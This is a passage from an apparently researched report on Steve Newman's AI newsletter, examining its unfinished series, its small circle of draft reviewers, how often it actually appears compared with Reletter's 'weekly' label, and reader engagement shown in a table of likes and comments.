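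The third part of Olvera's series, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, came out in late May or early June 2026. She planned a fourth on why public discussion neglects the obstacles she describes, but it is not known to have appeared. Newman's own "state of AI" series has two known parts. The first, on the pace of change, was probably *Is AI 2027 Coming True?*, and the second was *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Newman promised further parts on the effects of AI, its politics, and how people can find their way through the coming years, but none is known to have appeared. The only known post after June 2026 is Pariser's, on 12 October, though there may be others.

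Newman came closer to keeping an older promise, to compare four rival accounts of the future. In a note to Pariser's first report, he pointed readers to *When Decades Become Days* (on AI 2027) and *Lab vs. Life* (on Narayanan and Kapoor's view). The newsletter had therefore examined two of the four by autumn 2025, in separate posts rather than the single comparison he had planned.

Reading drafts also became a group activity. Olvera thanked six people for comments on each of her first two parts. Four were from outside the institute, including Sharkey and Montague, whose estimates she had used. Newman thanked ten people for help with his "state of AI" series, including Olvera, Stinebrickner-Kauffman, Pariser and Dave Kasten, whose praise for The Curve Newman had quoted in the announcement. Many of the same people write for the newsletter, comment on its drafts and attend its conference. They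 know the subject well, but a draft sent only to them may reach few people who think the whole approach is mistaken.

Newman also got some training as a writer in 2024 through the Roots of Progress Institute's part-time blog-building fellowship, which he recommended "highly" to his readers in 2026. He hasn't explained what it changed in his writing, but taking part shows that he was putting effort into the newsletter as a publication before he announced his own institute.

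### How often it appears

Reletter lists the newsletter as "weekly" and counts 76 issues by June 2026. Newman was posting by early April 2023, about 167 weeks before the listing, so 76 issues would average one every 15 or 16 days, or about 24 a year. If the count is right, the newsletter can't have been weekly throughout its life.

The most recent issues don't fit the label either. The latest five had appeared over roughly two months, about one a fortnight or perhaps slightly more, and the newest was already 19 days old.

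Newman said in the announcement that the newsletter would carry more information. If Reletter's total is complete, the pace in spring 2026 was close to the long-run average, so there was little increase. However, the newsletter may have started slowly and had a busy 2025, and Reletter gives no figures for separate years. Its count may also be too low, since a directory can easily miss early posts. In that case, the newsletter used to appear more often than the average suggests, and there is even less evidence of the promised increase.

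Web addresses don't help date the posts, because the whole archive seems to have moved to secondthoughts.ai, including the April 2023 post on GPT-4 and Stinebrickner-Kauffman's guest post, both published under the old title. Newman's contact address still begins with "amistrongeryet", as does the address of a preview image for Pariser's October 2026 post.

### Who reads it

Every issue is free. No subscriber figure is public, because Reletter shows its estimate only to paying customers. The best public evidence of readership is the likes and comments on recent posts, which Reletter recorded in June 2026.

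| Post | Age at listing | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* | 19 days | 14 | 4 |
| *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* | about a month | 33 | 13 |
| *Is AI 2027 Coming True?* | about a month | 126 | 25 |
| *Tacit Knowledge* | about two months | 52 | 25 |
| *The Centaur Era* | about two months | 39 | 5 |

Pariser's 2026 report had 48 likes, so a typical post seems to get a few dozen. Newman's post on AI 2027 got more than twice as many as any other in the table. It dealt with a famous forecast, and the forecasters joined the discussion, which also raised the number of comments. Likes are a poor measure of the total audience, since people can read a newsletter by email without liking it.

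The commenters include the AI 2027 forecasters, the critic of Olvera's laboratory claims, and someone who worked in the 1960s on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Another commenter, the kind of general reader Newman says he writes for, welcomed the institute because "I can't figure out what anyone is talking about half the time". Policymakers are harder to find, but they have good reasons not to argue in public under a newsletter.

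Newman has received some attention elsewhere. The Roots of Progress Institute lists five of his essays on its site, including *Software Too Cheap to Meter* and *Hyperproductivity*. The institute had trained him, so its list is weaker evidence of reach than a stranger's recommendation would be. In spring 2026 Nathan Labenz interviewed him on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, and they discussed the software tools he had built with Claude Code to organise his work.
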